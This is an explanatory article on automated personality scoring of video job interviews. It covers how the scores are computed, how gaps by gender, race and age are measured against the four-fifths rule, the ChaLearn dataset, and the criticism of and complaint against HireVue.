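# Automated personality scoring of video interviews and its score gaps by gender, race and age

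## How a video becomes a personality score, and how score gaps are measured

In an automated video interview, a job applicant reads a set question on a screen, records an answer of a minute or more, and goes on to the next question, with no interviewer present. Software then scores the recording. Some systems score personality traits, usually the five that psychologists call the Big Five, and an employer can use the scores to rank applicants or reject some of them before any staff member watches a video. Researchers have found that average scores can differ between men and women, between African-American and other candidates, and between older and younger ones. Whether such a difference is an error, and how much harm it does, depends on how the software produced the scores and how the employer uses them.

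### The Big Five and their appeal to employers

The Big Five model describes personality as a position on five trait scales, with most people near the middle of each. For *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) wrote one interview question per trait, intended to draw out related behaviour.

| Trait | What a high score means | What the question asked about |
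|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curiosity, imagination, interest in new ideas | A time the applicant needed to learn something new |
| Conscientiousness | Diligence, order, self-discipline | Keeping a long project on schedule |
| Extraversion | Sociability, energy, assertiveness | Having to speak up to get a point across |
| Agreeableness | Warmth, cooperation, trust in others | A coworker who wanted help at the expense of the applicant's own work |
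| Emotional stability | Calm under strain; a low score means frequent worry and changes of mood | A recent uncomfortable or difficult situation at work |

Psychologists also use the name neuroticism for the fifth scale when they score it in the opposite direction.

Employers want these scores because personality helps predict job performance. Conscientiousness predicts performance across a wide range of jobs, according to earlier research reviewed by Hickman and colleagues, and the other four traits predict it in jobs whose demands suit them. Employers usually measure personality with a questionnaire, but this works poorly in hiring because applicants can usually see which answer looks best. Scoring how people behave in an interview might avoid that problem, and it saves staff time. But applicants also have some control over how they behave in an interview. In the student samples that Hickman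 and colleagues collected, many participants prepared their answers at length or recorded them again, sometimes more than three times, to make a better impression.

### From recording to ranking

For *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021), 511 college students recorded mock interviews in which they answered six questions, in clips of one to three minutes each. The paper's system is fairly representative of how the early research tools worked.

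A speech-recognition service first transcribes the audio. A program then computes verbal features from the transcript. These are mostly counts of particular words, of two- and three-word phrases, and of words in the categories of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a widely used set of dictionaries that sort words by theme. Other software measures vocal features, including loudness, pitch, and small irregularities in the timing (jitter) and strength (shimmer) of the vocal cords' vibration. For the visual features, software estimates how active each of about twenty facial action units is in each frame. Action units are elementary facial movements, such as raising the inner eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the lips. A motion tracker also measures how much the body moves.

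A few minutes of video produce thousands of these frame-by-frame readings, but the model takes a single row of numbers for each person. Booth and colleagues reduced each series of readings to its median, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and range, then averaged these statistics over the six clips. Each applicant's row had about 7,877 numbers, of which roughly 7,502 were verbal, 125 vocal and 250 visual. A handful of vocal measurements can still affect the score more than thousands of rare phrases, because most phrases appear in few interviews.

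To turn the row of features into a personality score, the developers need a model trained on earlier recordings. Each recording has a label, which is the human-supplied score that the model learns to predict. Computer scientists often call the label "ground truth", although it can be inaccurate. Booth and colleagues used a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree puts a row of features through a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the loudness range is above a certain value or a phrase occurs more often than a certain threshold, and produces a number. The forest's prediction is the average over all the trees. During training, the algorithm picks the tests that best reproduce the labels.

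A flexible model with thousands of features can fit its training examples closely and still predict poorly for new people. The researchers therefore split the sample into five parts, trained a model on four, and predicted the fifth, repeating this until every participant had a prediction from a model trained without their data. They then compared the predictions with the labels using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relation.

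After training, our applicant's recording goes through the same measurements, and the fixed model turns the resulting features into a score, such as 4.6 for extraversion on a scale from 1 to 7. No person has rated this applicant. The employer can then rank all applicants by score and invite a set number from the top, or reject everyone below a cut-off.

### Self-reports and observer ratings

The labels come from either self-reports, in which the people in the training videos fill in a personality questionnaire about themselves, or observer ratings, in which other people watch the videos and rate the personalities of those in them. Hickman and colleagues collected both. Students in two of their samples answered a 50-item questionnaire. Research assistants, usually four or more per video, rated the same students on a ten-item form after one to two hours of training in what the traits mean and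 how to use the scale.

Researchers average ratings from several people because raters disagree. In their study of 511 students, Booth and colleagues had at least three raters per participant and reported an intraclass correlation of 0.67 for the averaged ratings. This means that roughly two thirds of the variation in those averages reflected differences between participants that the raters agreed on. The rest was disagreement among raters, which adds noise to the ratings used to train a model.

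Self-reports and observer ratings also measure different things. Hickman and colleagues use the psychologist Robert Hogan's distinction between identity, which self-reports capture, and reputation, which observer ratings capture. People know their own worries and private thoughts, which no camera records, but they like to think well of themselves. Observers don't have that motive, but they see only a few minutes of behaviour from someone who is trying to impress, and they bring their own stereotypes. Because raters and software work from the same recording, a model should reproduce observer ratings more easily than self-reports, and Hickman and colleagues found that it did.

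A model trained on observer ratings therefore predicts what a panel of strangers would have thought of the applicant. If strangers tend to underrate a group, even the most accurate model of their ratings will underrate that group too. For this reason, Booth and colleagues recommend diverse panels, rater training and checks on agreement between raters. Agreement is a limited safeguard, since raters who share a stereotype will also agree with each other.

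### Putting a number on a gap

A score gap is the difference between two groups' average scores, whatever caused it. If men average 4.9 for conscientiousness and women 5.1, the gap is 0.2 points. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how widely scores vary from person to person, so researchers usually divide the gap by the standard deviation of the scores and report a standardized gap, known as Cohen's d. For groups A and B with averages M, standard deviations s and sizes n:

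d = (M_A − M_B) / s

s² = [(n_A − 1)·s_A² + (n_B − 1)·s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2)

The second line is the pooled variance, an average of the two groups' variances that gives more weight to the larger group. If the pooled standard deviation in the example is 0.5 points, a gap of 0.2 points gives d = 0.4 in women's favour. The sign of d depends only on which group's average is subtracted from the other's. Booth and colleagues subtract women's average from men's, so a negative d in their work means that women scored higher. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The groups still overlap heavily at d = 0.4. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the lower-scoring group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

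Because d is the raw gap divided by the standard deviation, it can grow even when the raw gap doesn't change. Models that predict from noisy data tend to keep their predictions near the middle of the scale. In the 511-student study, the predictions ran from about 3 to 6, while the labels ran from 1 to 7. Booth and colleagues suggest that this narrower range may have contributed to larger values of d in the predictions than in the labels. However, if a model squeezed all scores towards the middle by the same factor, the raw gap and the standard deviation would shrink equally and d would not change. For d to rise, the model must have reduced the differences between individuals by a larger factor than the difference between the groups. The increase in d fully affects an employer's ranking of applicants, because a ranking depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread.

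### When a gap is bias

Measurement bias is systematic error that gives different scores to people of different groups who have the same true level of a trait. In symbols, with t for the true level, a measure is biased when for some t

average score of A at level t ≠ average score of B at level t.

A test is biased if people from different groups who are equal in the trait get different scores. A score gap compares whole groups, which may differ in the trait, so a gap alone cannot establish bias. Booth and colleagues give the example of a tape measure, which should show that men are taller than women on average and would be broken if it didn't. They take the principle from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the professional guidance for test developers in the United States, under which a group difference is a reason to examine the test more closely but not proof of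 bias.

Equal average scores don't show that a model treats groups fairly, either. Suppose that older applicants are more conscientious than younger ones by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and that a model has learned to mark down slow speech, which lowers older applicants' scores by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups' average scores would be equal, and an audit that compared only averages would find nothing wrong. Yet a typical older applicant would score below an equally conscientious younger one.

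Two groups can also have the same average score when the model is less accurate for one of them. It might rank men in nearly the right order and women almost at random, so the most suitable women lose places to less suitable women. To detect this, Booth and colleagues compute the Spearman correlation between scores and labels separately for each gender and compare the two. They count a lasting difference in accuracy between groups as a form of measurement bias in its own right.

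Errors of this sort get into a score in two ways, which psychologists call contamination and deficiency. Contamination means that the score picks up something irrelevant to the trait. Vocal pitch may be slightly related to personality, but it is much more closely related to gender, so a model that uses pitch can bring gender into the score even if gender was not an input. Deficiency means that the score misses something relevant, as happens when face-analysis software detects expressions less reliably on darker skin. If either problem affects all applicants equally, as when a microphone muffles every voice, the scores are less accurate but not biased.

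The practical trouble with the definition is the true level t, which nobody can observe. Researchers put the label in its place and ask whether people with equal labels get equal scores. It helps to split the gap in a model's scores, measured on the same scale as the labels, into three parts:

gap in scores = true gap + gap added by the labels + gap added by the model.

The first two terms add up to the gap in the labels, which researchers can measure, along with the gap in the scores. The difference between these two gaps is what the model has added, and Booth and colleagues estimate it by comparing d in the predictions with d in the labels. Comparing scores with labels cannot separate the first two terms. If raters find women warmer than equally agreeable men, the labels contain that error, and a model that reproduces it exactly will show no added gap. Detecting the error requires outside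 evidence about the trait, or an experiment that changes a person's apparent group but not their behaviour.

### From scores to selection

Applicants do not feel a d of 0.4 directly. They feel being invited or turned away, and US regulators accordingly look at selection. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through, and the impact ratio compares two such rates:

selection rate = number selected from the group / number of applicants from the group

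impact ratio = lower selection rate / higher selection rate

*Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the calculation with 50 men and 50 women competing for ten places. If three men and seven women succeed, the selection rates are 6% and 14%, and the impact ratio is 6/14, or 0.43.

The benchmark for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, which dates from federal guidelines of 1978. Under the current text, published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces US law on job discrimination, agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The rule applies to race, sex and ethnic group. The guidelines leave age discrimination to a separate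 statute, though researchers can still compute the same ratio for older and younger applicants. The rule is a rough guide for enforcement and has never been the legal test. The EEOC planned in mid-2026 to rescind the guidelines, while the underlying statute stayed in force, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

The impact ratio that results from a standardized gap depends on the share of applicants the employer selects. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and their averages are 0.4 standard deviations apart, at +0.2 and −0.2. To select the top 10% of the whole pool, the employer has to set the cut-off at about 1.31. That is 1.11 standard deviations above the higher group's average, which 13.4% of its members exceed, and 1.51 above the lower group's average, which 6.6% of its members exceed. Dividing the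 second rate by the first gives an impact ratio of 0.49. The rest of the table is calculated the same way with other cut-offs.

| Share of all applicants selected | Selection rate, higher group | Selection rate, lower group | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 0.49 | Fails |
| Top 50% | 57.9% | 42.1% | 0.73 | Fails |
| Top 80% | 85.5% | 74.5% | 0.87 | Passes |

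The scores are the same in all three rows. Only the share of applicants the employer selects changes, and the ratio crosses 0.8 when that share is about 66%. A normal curve thins out faster further from the middle, so a fixed gap removes a larger fraction of a group when the bar is high. An employer who picks the top 10% would fail the rule with a gap of only about 0.13 standard deviations, well under what researchers conventionally call small. An employer who picks the top 50% would fail it with a gap of about 0.28.

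A claim that a tool "passes the four-fifths rule" is therefore almost meaningless unless it also states the share selected, because a vendor can test a product at a lenient cut-off and a customer can then use it at a strict one. Even in the last row, where the tool passes, the employer rejects 25.5% of the lower group and 14.5% of the higher one, so members of the lower group are rejected about 1.8 times as often.

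Equal average scores do not guarantee equal selection rates either. Suppose two groups have the same average, but one group's scores are spread 20% more widely. More of that group will score at both extremes, so an employer who takes the top 10% will get an impact ratio of about 0.66 even though the average scores are equal. Real scores rarely follow normal curves with equal spreads, so an auditor does better to compute selection rates from the actual scores, at the employer's real cut-off, than to infer them from d.

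### What chance does to small numbers

An impact ratio also varies considerably by chance. In their second study, Booth and colleagues drew a balanced sample of 262 men and 262 women and looked at the top 10%, or about 52 people. If those 52 places were assigned by lottery, a split of 29 from one gender and 23 from the other would be quite ordinary, and it gives a ratio of 0.79. Over many such lotteries, the lower selection rate divided by the higher averages about 0.82. It falls below 0.8 about 46% of the time, so a tool with no gap would fail the four-fifths rule in nearly half of audits this size.

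This is partly because the ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher one, so it can never exceed 1, and chance differences in either direction lower it. If women's rate were always divided by men's, chance differences would produce values on both sides of 1, making it easier to see whether a tool consistently favors one gender.

Booth and colleagues built one version of their visual model by deleting features that revealed gender, which removed practically all of its features and left something close to this lottery. Over 100 random repetitions, its impact ratio averaged 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Pure chance would give an average of 0.82 and the same standard deviation. At this sample size, an average of 0.80 is therefore very little evidence that a model is fair or unfair. The full visual model averaged 0.52, which is well outside what a lottery would usually produce.

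In the smaller example, three men and seven women fill ten places, a ratio of 0.43 that Booth and colleagues call quite unfair. If the ten people were chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 32% of the time.

The EEOC guidelines make some allowance for this. A ratio below four fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. Agencies may then look at results over a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. A ratio above four fifths can still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. The best remedy is more data. With groups ten times as large, 2,620 men and 2,620 women competing for 520 places, a lottery would give an average ratio of about 0.94, and the ratio would fall below 0.8 less than one time in a hundred.

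## 2011 to 2019: models learn to predict strangers' first impressions

Much of the early research used video blogs, because YouTube offered thousands of recordings of people talking alone to a camera. For *You Are Known by How You Vlog* (2011), Biel, Aran and Gatica-Perez collected 442 video blogs and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to rate each speaker's personality, with five ratings per video. Using only how the speakers sounded and moved, the researchers could predict 34% of the variance in the extraversion ratings. This figure, called R², is 100% when predictions match the ratings exactly and zero when they are no better than giving everyone the average rating. In *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019), Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues reviewed this early work and reported that observers judged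 extraversion more easily than the other traits and that models predicted it best.

Interviews were harder to collect. Laurent Son Nguyen and colleagues recorded 62 people applying for a real temporary job, and one master's student in organizational psychology rated them. Iftekhar Naim and colleagues recorded 138 mock interviews with MIT students and averaged the ratings of nine Mechanical Turk workers. In 2017, Chen, Zhao and colleagues described these small samples, each from one place, as a main weakness of the field in *Automated Video Interview Judgment on a Large-Sized Corpus Collected Online*.

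One of the small studies did compare men with women. Muralidhar, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Training on the Job*, recorded 169 mock interviews with 100 students at a Swiss hotel school. Research assistants asked the questions face to face. Five master's students in psychology then watched the first two minutes of each interview and rated ten qualities, such as competence, enthusiasm and persuasiveness, which partly overlap with the Big Five.

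The ratings did not differ significantly between men and women, although with 96 interviews of women and 73 of men, a gap of up to about 0.3 standard deviations could easily have gone unnoticed. The model predicted men's ratings more accurately than women's. Across the ten qualities, R² ranged from 0.13 to 0.46 for men's interviews but never exceeded 0.12 for women's. For four qualities, R² for women's interviews was negative, meaning that the model did worse than guessing the average.

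Muralidhar and colleagues found a likely reason in the speech features. Men who often fell silent made a much worse overall impression (correlations between −0.47 and −0.67), while the relationship was weak for women (−0.23). Speaking for longer was linked to a better impression only among men. The researchers suggest that raters expect and reward forceful speech from men but do not expect it from women. A model that relies on loudness and talking time would then rank men fairly well and women almost at random. The model's reported performance is probably too high for both groups, because 69 of the students took part twice and the same person could appear in both the training and the test data.

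### The ChaLearn First Impressions dataset

Deep neural networks, which can learn directly from raw images and sound, need far more examples than this. In 2016 ChaLearn, an organisation that runs machine-learning competitions, released a dataset large enough to train them. It has 10,000 clips, averaging 15 seconds each, cut from 3,060 YouTube videos of people speaking English to a camera (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018, *Explaining First Impressions*). The clips average about 43 words, according to ChaLearn's *Dataset description*.

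Competitors trained their models on 6,000 clips and tuned them on 2,000, and the organisers kept the remaining 2,000 for the final test. The organisers split the data by clip rather than by person, so 84% of the test clips came from videos that also had clips in the training set. A model could therefore do well partly by recognising a speaker or a room.

About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers supplied the labels. Each worker saw two clips side by side and answered six questions with "left", "right" or "don't know". The organisers used comparisons rather than scores because one worker's 4 may be another worker's 5. Five questions asked who seemed more friendly (for extraversion), authentic (agreeableness), organized (conscientiousness), comfortable (emotional stability) and imaginative (openness). The sixth asked which person the worker would rather invite to a job interview. A single adjective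 measures a trait less fully than the ten-item form that Hickman and colleagues gave their raters.

The workers judged about 345,000 pairs, or roughly 69 comparisons per clip. To turn these choices into scores, the organisers fitted a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which is also a common way to rank chess players from the results of their games. It gives each clip a number w for each question and assumes that

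probability that a worker chooses A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_A − w_B)).

If A and B have the same number, each wins half the time. If A's number is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time. An algorithm found the numbers that made the workers' actual choices most probable, and the organisers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. This gave comparable scores even to clips that no worker saw together.

The scores are noisy. Escalante and colleagues used them to predict choices left out of the calculation, and a little over 65% of the predictions were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only one worker judged each pair, so nobody could check whether workers agreed in the original data. In a follow-up experiment, 12 people judged the same 100 pairs. They agreed more than expected by chance on every trait, most on who was organized and least on who was imaginative.

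The five trait scores together account for 91% of the variance in the interview label, so the label is close to a weighted average of them and adds little information. This may be because the workers had no job description, CV or answers to interview questions. They answered all six questions about the same 15 seconds of video, probably from one general impression.

The clips are not interviews, and the speakers were not applying for anything. They filled in no personality questionnaires, so the labels can't be compared with self-reports. Annotators watched the clips and marked each speaker as male or female and as Asian, Caucasian or African-American. By their labels, 55% of the speakers are women, 86% are white, 11% are African-American and 3% are Asian. The Asian group amounts to only about 90 videos. According to ChaLearn's *First Impressions V2 (CVPR'17)*, one to three annotators also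 placed each speaker in one of eight age bands. ChaLearn's *Data description* lists a second set of ages, along with attractiveness scores, that researchers estimated by computer. These cover only the white speakers because the researchers wanted to keep race out of that analysis.

The same page strongly advises against using the data to build systems that make decisions affecting people's lives. Yet the 2017 competition asked entrants to decide which speakers deserved a job interview, and researchers kept using the dataset to study hiring software for years.

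### Which groups got higher labels

Escalante and colleagues correlated the labels with gender and race. Women received higher scores than men on every trait except agreeableness, where there was almost no difference. On all five traits, white speakers tended to receive higher scores and African-American speakers lower ones. The strongest correlation with gender was 0.207, for extraversion, and the strongest with being African-American was −0.100, for openness. The researchers therefore concluded that the gender bias was stronger than the racial bias.

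That comparison is misleading, because a correlation depends on the size of the group as well as on the size of the gap. Only 11% of the speakers are African-American, and a small group cannot account for much of the variation in the whole dataset, however badly it fares. The correlation r can be converted into a standardized gap using the group's share of the speakers, p:

d = r / √[p(1 − p)(1 − r²)].

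| Label | Correlation with being a woman | Correlation with being African-American | d, women minus men | d, African-American minus all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.169 | −0.100 | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.081 | −0.074 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Extraversion | 0.207 | −0.068 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| Agreeableness | −0.023 | −0.068 | −0.05 | −0.22 |
| Emotional stability | 0.054 | −0.053 | 0.11 | −0.17 |
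| Interview | 0.069 | −0.068 | 0.14 | −0.22 |

On this scale, gender matters more than race for extraversion and slightly more for openness. Race matters more for the other three traits and for the interview label, which is the closest to a hiring decision.

The invitation rates differ in the same direction. Escalante and colleagues counted a speaker as invited if the interview score was above average. By this measure, 56.0% of women and 49.5% of men were invited, as were 56.2% of Asian, 53.9% of white and 44.4% of African-American speakers. The impact ratio is 0.88 for men compared with women. For African-American speakers, it is 0.82 compared with white speakers and 0.79, just under four fifths, compared with Asian speakers, the group with the highest rate. About half of all speakers pass this cut-off. If the scores were normally distributed and an employer invited only the top 10%, a gap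 of 0.22 standard deviations would produce a ratio of about 0.67.

Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues re-examined the workers' original choices in *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020). When a woman was paired with a man, workers picked the woman as friendlier 55.3% of the time. After the conversion into scores, the woman had the higher extraversion score in 61.6% of those pairs. When a white speaker was paired with an African-American speaker, workers picked the white speaker as more imaginative 53.6% of the time, and the conversion raised this to 59.1%. The researchers warn that the conversion can magnify bias.

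Some of that increase comes from converting noisy choices into a ranking, not from workers becoming more prejudiced. If workers prefer A to B 55% of the time, the conversion gives A the higher score, and anyone who ranks by score will put A first every time. A model trained on the scores starts from this fixed order rather than from the workers' slight preference.

The pairs also show a much wider racial gap in the interview label among women than among men, which separate averages for gender and race would hide. When both speakers were women, the white woman had the higher interview score in 60.5% of pairs and the African-American woman in 37.7%, with the rest tied. When both were men, the figures were 51.3% and 47.0%. In pairs of an African-American woman and a white man, the man more often had the higher score, even though women did better overall.

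Researchers usually call these gaps bias, but they could partly reflect real differences between the speakers. That explanation is less plausible for attractiveness, since it is hard to see why better-looking people would be so much more organized. Jacques Junior and colleagues estimated the white speakers' attractiveness from their faces and compared only people of the same gender. Raters tended to favor the more attractive person, more often as the difference in looks grew, and the effect was strongest when both people were women.

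### From labels to predictions

A model trained to predict these labels also learns their gaps. If training minimises squared errors, the best prediction for a person with features x is the average label of everyone with those features:

f(x) = average of label y, given x.

A face and a voice usually reveal whether the speaker is a man or a woman. If the features separate the two groups, the average of f over all women equals their average label, and the same holds for men, so the predictions have exactly the same gap as the labels. Removing the gap would lower the model's measured accuracy, because its developers test it against labels that contain the same gap. Real models only approximate f, and some later models trained on ChaLearn data had wider gaps than their labels.

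The winner of the 2017 competition used the face, the voice and the background scene. Its accuracy for the interview label was 0.921, where 1 is perfect, but predicting the average score for every clip gave 0.882. When Escalante and colleagues gave a version of the system the simpler task of sorting clips into above and below average, it was right 77% of the time.

It was still right 71% of the time when given only the first image of each clip, which showed the speaker's face and the room. Most of what the model could learn about who deserved an interview was therefore available before the speaker said a word. A model that counted the words in the transcript scored 0.885, barely better than predicting the average.

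The winning system also repeated the labels' pattern by age. Between ages 19 and 60, men's chance of an invitation in the labels rose steadily, while women's was highest at 19 to 24 and then fell. On the test clips, the model's predictions rose similarly with age for men. For women, they peaked slightly later than in the labels, at 25 to 32. The predictions differed most from the labels for people under 19 or over 60, who make up only 3.5% of the data. Jacques Junior and colleagues found a similar difference between men and women among white speakers, using their computer-estimated ages. Workers tended to prefer the older of two men, except on openness and extraversion, and the younger of two women on most questions.

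### The people who supply the labels

Answers to interview questions might give raters less reason to rely on looks. Chen and colleagues asked 260 people across the United States to record answers to eight questions about their work, with up to two minutes for each. Five experienced raters at Educational Testing Service, a large testing organisation, scored the answers for the Big Five traits and for a hiring recommendation. Models that used only the transcripts told high from low trait ratings with an F1 of about 0.8 (F1 measures classification accuracy from 0 to 1), while models that used facial features reached about 0.55 at best. Part of the transcripts' advantage may be artificial, because the raters used different forms for different types of question and a transcript shows which question the person was answering. Transcripts predicted the hiring recommendation less well, with an F1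 of 0.66.

Leong, Roohr and colleagues tested the hiring ratings from the same recordings for bias in *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019). Two coders noted things that should have no bearing on the job: the person's gender, race, age, weight, accent, attractiveness and facial marks, how much of the room was visible, and what was on the wall. A random forest given only these codes predicted whether an answer was rated above average with an F1 of 0.742, compared with 0.727 for a neural network that used speech, voice and facial expressions.

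This result is weaker than it seems because each person gave eight answers, and answers from the same person appeared in both the training and the test data. The nine codes together nearly identify an individual, so the forest may have learned which people did well rather than which characteristics the raters favoured. The results of the simpler methods support this suspicion. Logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each characteristic and is poor at memorising combinations, reached only 0.572, while labelling every answer above average would have scored 0.675. Leong and colleagues left open whether their findings would hold for new interviewees.

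Labels may also depend on who does the rating. For *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) ran one experiment with graders in the United States and another with graders in India. They randomly assigned graders to read an interview's transcript, hear its audio or watch the video, and measured characteristics such as the graders' reliance on feelings, authoritarian attitudes and views on women's rights. The assessment company Aspiring Minds supplied the interviews, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper. The researchers found that graders can differ systematically and that a model can correct for some of these differences if developers measure them during training. Making such corrections with ChaLearn's labels would require information about the workers who made them.

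HireVue, which sells automated video interviews, also examined the ChaLearn labels. Its director of data science published the results in a post on the company's website, *The Impact of First Impressions on Hiring* (Zuloaga, 2019). HireVue used its own models to estimate each speaker's age, race, gender and attractiveness. Women scored higher than men on every label except agreeableness, and white and Asian speakers scored higher than black speakers on all six labels. Workers rated older people as more conscientious and emotionally stable but less agreeable, open and extraverted, and were less inclined to invite them to an interview. Attractiveness made a bigger difference to the labels than age, race or gender.

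This vendor's analysis presents its results in charts without significance tests. It uses the same labels as the earlier findings on gender and race, so it cannot independently confirm them. Its result for age differs from that of Escalante and colleagues, who found that men's chances rose through working age. HireVue had a commercial interest in Zuloaga's conclusion that human first impressions are unreliable and that employers therefore need a properly audited algorithm to check them against. But an algorithm trained on these labels would favour the same people as the workers did.

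## 2019 to 2021: employers adopt the tools and outsiders test them

Employers had already begun to score real applicants while researchers trained models on video blogs and mock interviews. HireVue added automated scoring to its video-interview software in 2014. By October 2019, more than 100 employers, including Hilton and Unilever, had used it on over a million job seekers, according to Harwell's Washington Post article *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019). Hickman and colleagues name myInterview and Yobs as two other vendors that assessed personality from video. Retorio, a Munich start-up, sold Big Five scores.

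A standard HireVue assessment took 30 minutes and had about six questions. HireVue's chief psychologist, Nathan Mondragon, told Harwell that it could yield up to 500,000 data points, and that facial action units could make up 29% of the score. Words and voice made up the rest. The employer received a report on qualities such as "conscientiousness & responsibility" and "personal stability", which HireVue defined as coping with irritable customers or co-workers. The software also sorted applicants into high, medium and low tiers by predicted success. Employers could still pick someone from the bottom tier, but several told Harwell they mostly looked at the people the system ranked highly.

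For each job, some of the employer's current staff, from high achievers to low ones, took HireVue's assessment. HireVue then matched their recordings with their results at work, such as whether they met sales quotas or how quickly they resolved customers' calls. Using these results as labels avoids the research datasets' reliance on strangers' first impressions, but *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes two other problems. Job evaluations can be biased against minorities, and an employer has no performance data for the people it turned away. If a call centre employs hardly anyone over 50, the model has hardly any examples of how a good older worker looks and sounds.

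Clients said the tools saved time and money. Hilton's executives credited the automated interviews with cutting average hiring time from six weeks to five days. Unilever reported saving 100,000 hours of interviewing and about $1 million a year, and its head of human resources said the system had helped raise "diversity hires" by about 16%. The 16% figure is weak evidence about score gaps because it doesn't separate the effect of the scores from anything else Unilever changed.

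### What vendors disclosed

In April 2019 Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 vendors of automated hiring assessments, including their reports and webinars. Six of the vendors analysed video, and the table shows what those six disclosed.

| Vendor | How it fitted the assessment to an employer | Validation information | What it said about bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and Above | Tailored, without the employer's data | None | Mentioned bias |
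| HireVue | Employer's data, or a ready-made model | None | Cited the four-fifths rule |
| Knockri | Tailored, without the employer's data | None | Mentioned bias |
| LaunchPad Recruits | Not stated | None | Mentioned bias |
| myInterview | Not stated | None | Claimed compliance |
| Yobs | Employer's data, or tailored without it | None | Discussed adverse impact |

HireVue advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment" without publishing a validation study on its site. 8 and Above profiled more than 60 traits, and its sample profile came from a 30-second video. Raghavan and colleagues looked only at public material and didn't ask for demonstrations, so they may have missed testing that the vendors didn't publish.

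Raghavan and colleagues attribute vendors' greater attention to bias than to validity to the law. Under the federal guidelines, an employer has to validate a selection procedure only if it has an adverse impact, so a vendor that keeps selection rates close together spares its customers from having to show that the scores are valid. HireVue tested its models for adverse impact before release and, where it found any, removed or reduced the weight of features that were closely correlated with the group in question. This can produce similar selection rates, but so can choosing at random from enough applicants, so similar rates are not evidence that the scores are valid.

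Hickman and colleagues note that some vendors let employers ask questions that weren't used to train the model. They knew of no earlier study that had tested whether a model still works when the questions change.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), EPIC accused the company of unfair and deceptive practices, which the FTC has the power to act against.

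The deception charge concerned HireVue's assurance to applicants that it "does not use facial recognition technology". EPIC argued that the FTC's definition of the term covers any technology that analyses facial geometry to predict demographic characteristics, expression or emotion. HireVue used the term more narrowly, saying that it did not try to identify people, according to The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019). The dispute was about what companies may tell the public and did not depend on whether the scores were accurate.

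The unfairness charge was broader. A practice is legally unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. EPIC argued that applicants lost jobs because of secret scores, could not opt out or meaningfully challenge the result, and gained nothing that other hiring methods couldn't provide. It added that HireVue had not ensured that its scores were accurate, reliable and valid, or established that they were free of unfair bias. EPIC said these failures breached the Universal Guidelines for AI, a set of human-rights principles presented at a 2018 meeting of data protection and privacy commissioners. It also alleged a breach of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the United States had endorsed, because HireVue could not be held accountable for its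 secret algorithms and applicants could neither understand nor challenge their scores. In its case summary, *In re HireVue*, EPIC also objects to training on an employer's top performers, since this can carry past hiring biases forward.

HireVue did not respond when The Washington Post asked about the complaint, but its chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, had answered most of these points in Harwell's article two weeks earlier. On secrecy, Larsen said an applicant's score was "not relevant" to the applicant, and that when 1,000 people apply for one job, 999 are rejected with or without AI. On bias, he said HireVue checked its results for adverse impact using "world-class bias testing". On hiring people who resemble existing staff, he said both low and high achievers took the assessment. HireVue declined to allow an independent audit of the system, though Larsen said the company was exploring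 the idea.

EPIC said 700 employers relied on the assessments. Harwell gives that figure for employers using HireVue's video software as a whole, and more than 100 for those using the automated scoring. More importantly, EPIC's charges rest on what HireVue had failed to show, and include no measured gap between any two groups. Outsiders could hardly have measured one without access to the scores, and they could not check HireVue's assurances about bias testing either.

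Senators Kamala Harris, Patty Murray and Elizabeth Warren also wrote to the EEOC, asking it to report on whether facial analysis in hiring was legal and what problems it might cause, and Illinois passed a law on notice and consent. Raghavan and colleagues connect the senators' letter with studies in which commercial face-analysis products made more errors for some races and genders than for others. Larsen responded to that concern by saying that HireVue had trained its algorithms on the deepest and most diverse set of facial action units available, with people from many countries. Better training data can reduce errors in detecting a smile, but a model can still use the face to infer age or ethnicity, which Raghavan and colleagues treat as a separate risk.

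### Can software read character from a face?

Some critics thought no amount of testing would help because the idea itself was unsound. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, called it "pseudoscience". The linguistics blog Language Log titled its post on HireVue *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*, after two writers from earlier centuries who claimed they could read character or criminality from people's features.

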